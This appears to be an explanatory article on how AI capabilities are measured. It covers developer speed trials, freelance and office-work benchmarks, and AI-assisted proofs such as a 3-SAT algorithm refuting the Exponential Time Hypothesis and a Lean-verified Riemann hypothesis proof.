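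METR doesn't claim that this is a basic limit on what the models can do. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would get the maintainer's comments and try again. All the agents are now at least a year old. METR found some signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that finding is weaker than the main one.

### Did AI make experienced developers faster?

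AI-written code that needs another hour of work can still save time if writing it by hand would have taken three. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

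The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. So people's impressions of how much a model helps them can be as misleading as a benchmark score.

METR's follow-up, which used newer tools and more developers, estimated a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically significant. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they would have hated to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the estimates likely understate the speedup. The first trial's 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and no equally reliable measurement exists for current ones.

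### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does not use automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes it as 240 real projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, graphic design, animation, data analysis and web apps, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. According to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth \$200. The average is about 25 hours, so a few projects are much larger than the rest.

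An agent has to complete each project by itself, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

When the index came out in October 2025, the agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5 percent. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5. Import AI (2026) reported that the best rate had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. The increase, from six projects to about 39, is far more than chance could explain. The July figure doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

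The rise is good evidence that models have improved at paid work as well as on benchmarks. An agent that fails five projects in six is still far from replacing a freelancer. But much of the work in the index is visual, such as 3D models, technical drawings and video, and perception is one of the models' weaknesses. The low success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do at other work, such as writing and editing.

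A much larger study of written work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. It found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. If developers were only preparing models for a handful of tests, we wouldn't expect steady gains across thousands of ordinary tasks. However, the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it can't show whether the improvement extends to the rest of a job.

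Even the RLI is easier than a job in one respect, because each project comes with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI and two other tests of professional work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to come with greater usefulness in real work. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they think even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

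### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the office

Epoch AI has tried to test models on something closer to a real job by giving them its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, in October 2026, which tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65 percent on the list of requirements.

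Epoch AI may be able to use much less than two thirds of the work from a model that scores 65 percent. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60 percent of the time. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because one serious mistake tends to cause others, but a model can still meet most requirements and rarely produce something ready to publish.

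In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on such tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though Fable and Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

These results are compatible because the ECI compares models with one another, and no score on its scale represents "as good as an employee". A model can have the highest score yet and still fall short of that level. The November result is limited because it comes from a small set of tasks at one research organisation, which also set the standard. Another employer might accept a lower standard, particularly at a much lower price.

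The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also tests models on professional work, using GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They describe Claude Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

Tests with human judges are slow and expensive, but evaluators may need more of them. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon measure has saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Some researchers have moved on to case studies, such as Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

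### Why an unsolved problem has no leaked answer

A model that answers a benchmark item correctly may have seen the answer, or a problem with the same solution, during training. That can't explain a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved before. The training data may contain useful techniques, partial results and failed attempts, but the model has to combine them into an argument that nobody has written down.

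A proof is also nearly impossible to guess, and software can check every step if the system writes it in Lean.

Open problems are therefore a much stronger test than benchmarks for whether a model can do more than recall. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems. They include a faster way to multiply large matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Both results have formal versions in Lean.

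### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, AI refuted one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

$$(x \lor y \lor \neg z) \land (\neg x \lor z \lor w).$$

Each letter is either true or false, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Trying every combination of values for $n$ letters takes up to $2^n$ attempts, which is about a million for 20 letters and about a billion billion for 60.

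In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no method could be fundamentally better than this. Every algorithm for 3-SAT would need time at least $2^{cn}$, for some constant $c > 0$. A cleverer algorithm might make $c$ smaller but could never bring it to zero. Researchers used this assumption to show that many other problems were hard.

OpenAI's algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, runs in time

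$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of bracketed clauses. The exponent is $n$ multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for large enough formulas the algorithm beats $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits an internal research version of Claude with finding the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as varied as tensor networks and the octonions, so the model made heavy use of existing mathematics. But it couldn't have taken the algorithm itself from earlier work,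 because most mathematicians believed such an algorithm was impossible.

People contributed mainly afterwards, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions of the proof and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study it. Two companies' models reached similar results independently, which makes a lucky accident less likely. It may also mean that existing techniques were enough to prove the result, but nobody had combined them in the right way.

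This discovery is far more impressive than a high benchmark score, but it has no direct practical use. If we use base-2 logarithms and leave out constants, the factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent is still about 0.97 for a formula with a million letters. It falls to 0.13 only at $2^{10{,}000}$ letters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. In a later post on Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use for such problems.

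### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. There is a good estimate of how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a very tight limit on its error. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

He published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a written paper. A mistake in a proof of that length would be hard for a person to find, so the checks are important. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four of them:

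1. Experts had carefully checked that the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which was already in the standard library, says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not a similar but easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, some by outside developers in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

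Someone could also cheat by adding a convenient assumption to a proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) ruled this out by showing that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities have "full confidence" in the proof.

Alpöge writes that he found the proof "working with Claude", in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. By his account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a leading expert and a model can do together,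 and it is hard to say how far either would have got alone.

An earlier attempt involved much less human guidance. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, but didn't prove the hypothesis.

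"Unsolved" strictly means that nobody has published a solution. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. Because it was private and unfinished, it is unlikely to have been in Claude's training data, and it can't account for hundreds of solutions to other problems.

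Experts had little warning from benchmark scores. Although the models' scores were public, expert forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Williams also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

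### How far the discoveries reach

These results refute the claim that models can only reproduce stored answers, but they are weaker evidence about how often a model will succeed. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's system solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. If that figure refers to the 372 solved problems, the system must have attempted more than 3,700. The list of successes alone therefore gives a much more favorable impression of the system than the full record does.

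Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well, because a system can fail many times in private and publish only what works. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a checker recognises a correct proof. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

The model is equally able with or without a checker, but without one the user gets a single attempt, which will almost certainly be wrong. Most office work has no checker like Lean, so a manager who received 5,000 drafts of a research plan would have to read them to find the good one.

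This could explain how models can refute a famous hypothesis and fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees within a month. Mathematics also has plenty of training data and checkable answers. Williams suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The ability may also extend further, because much of what the August attempt required, such as dividing up a large task, testing ideas and dropping bad ones, is useful in almost any job. But in October, the month OpenAI announced its refutation, its own coding agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them.

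It is less clear whether the systems have had fundamentally new ideas. In August 2026, Epoch AI's impression was that mathematicians considered AI's insights so far to be the kind people regularly have, but the largest results came after that. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own.
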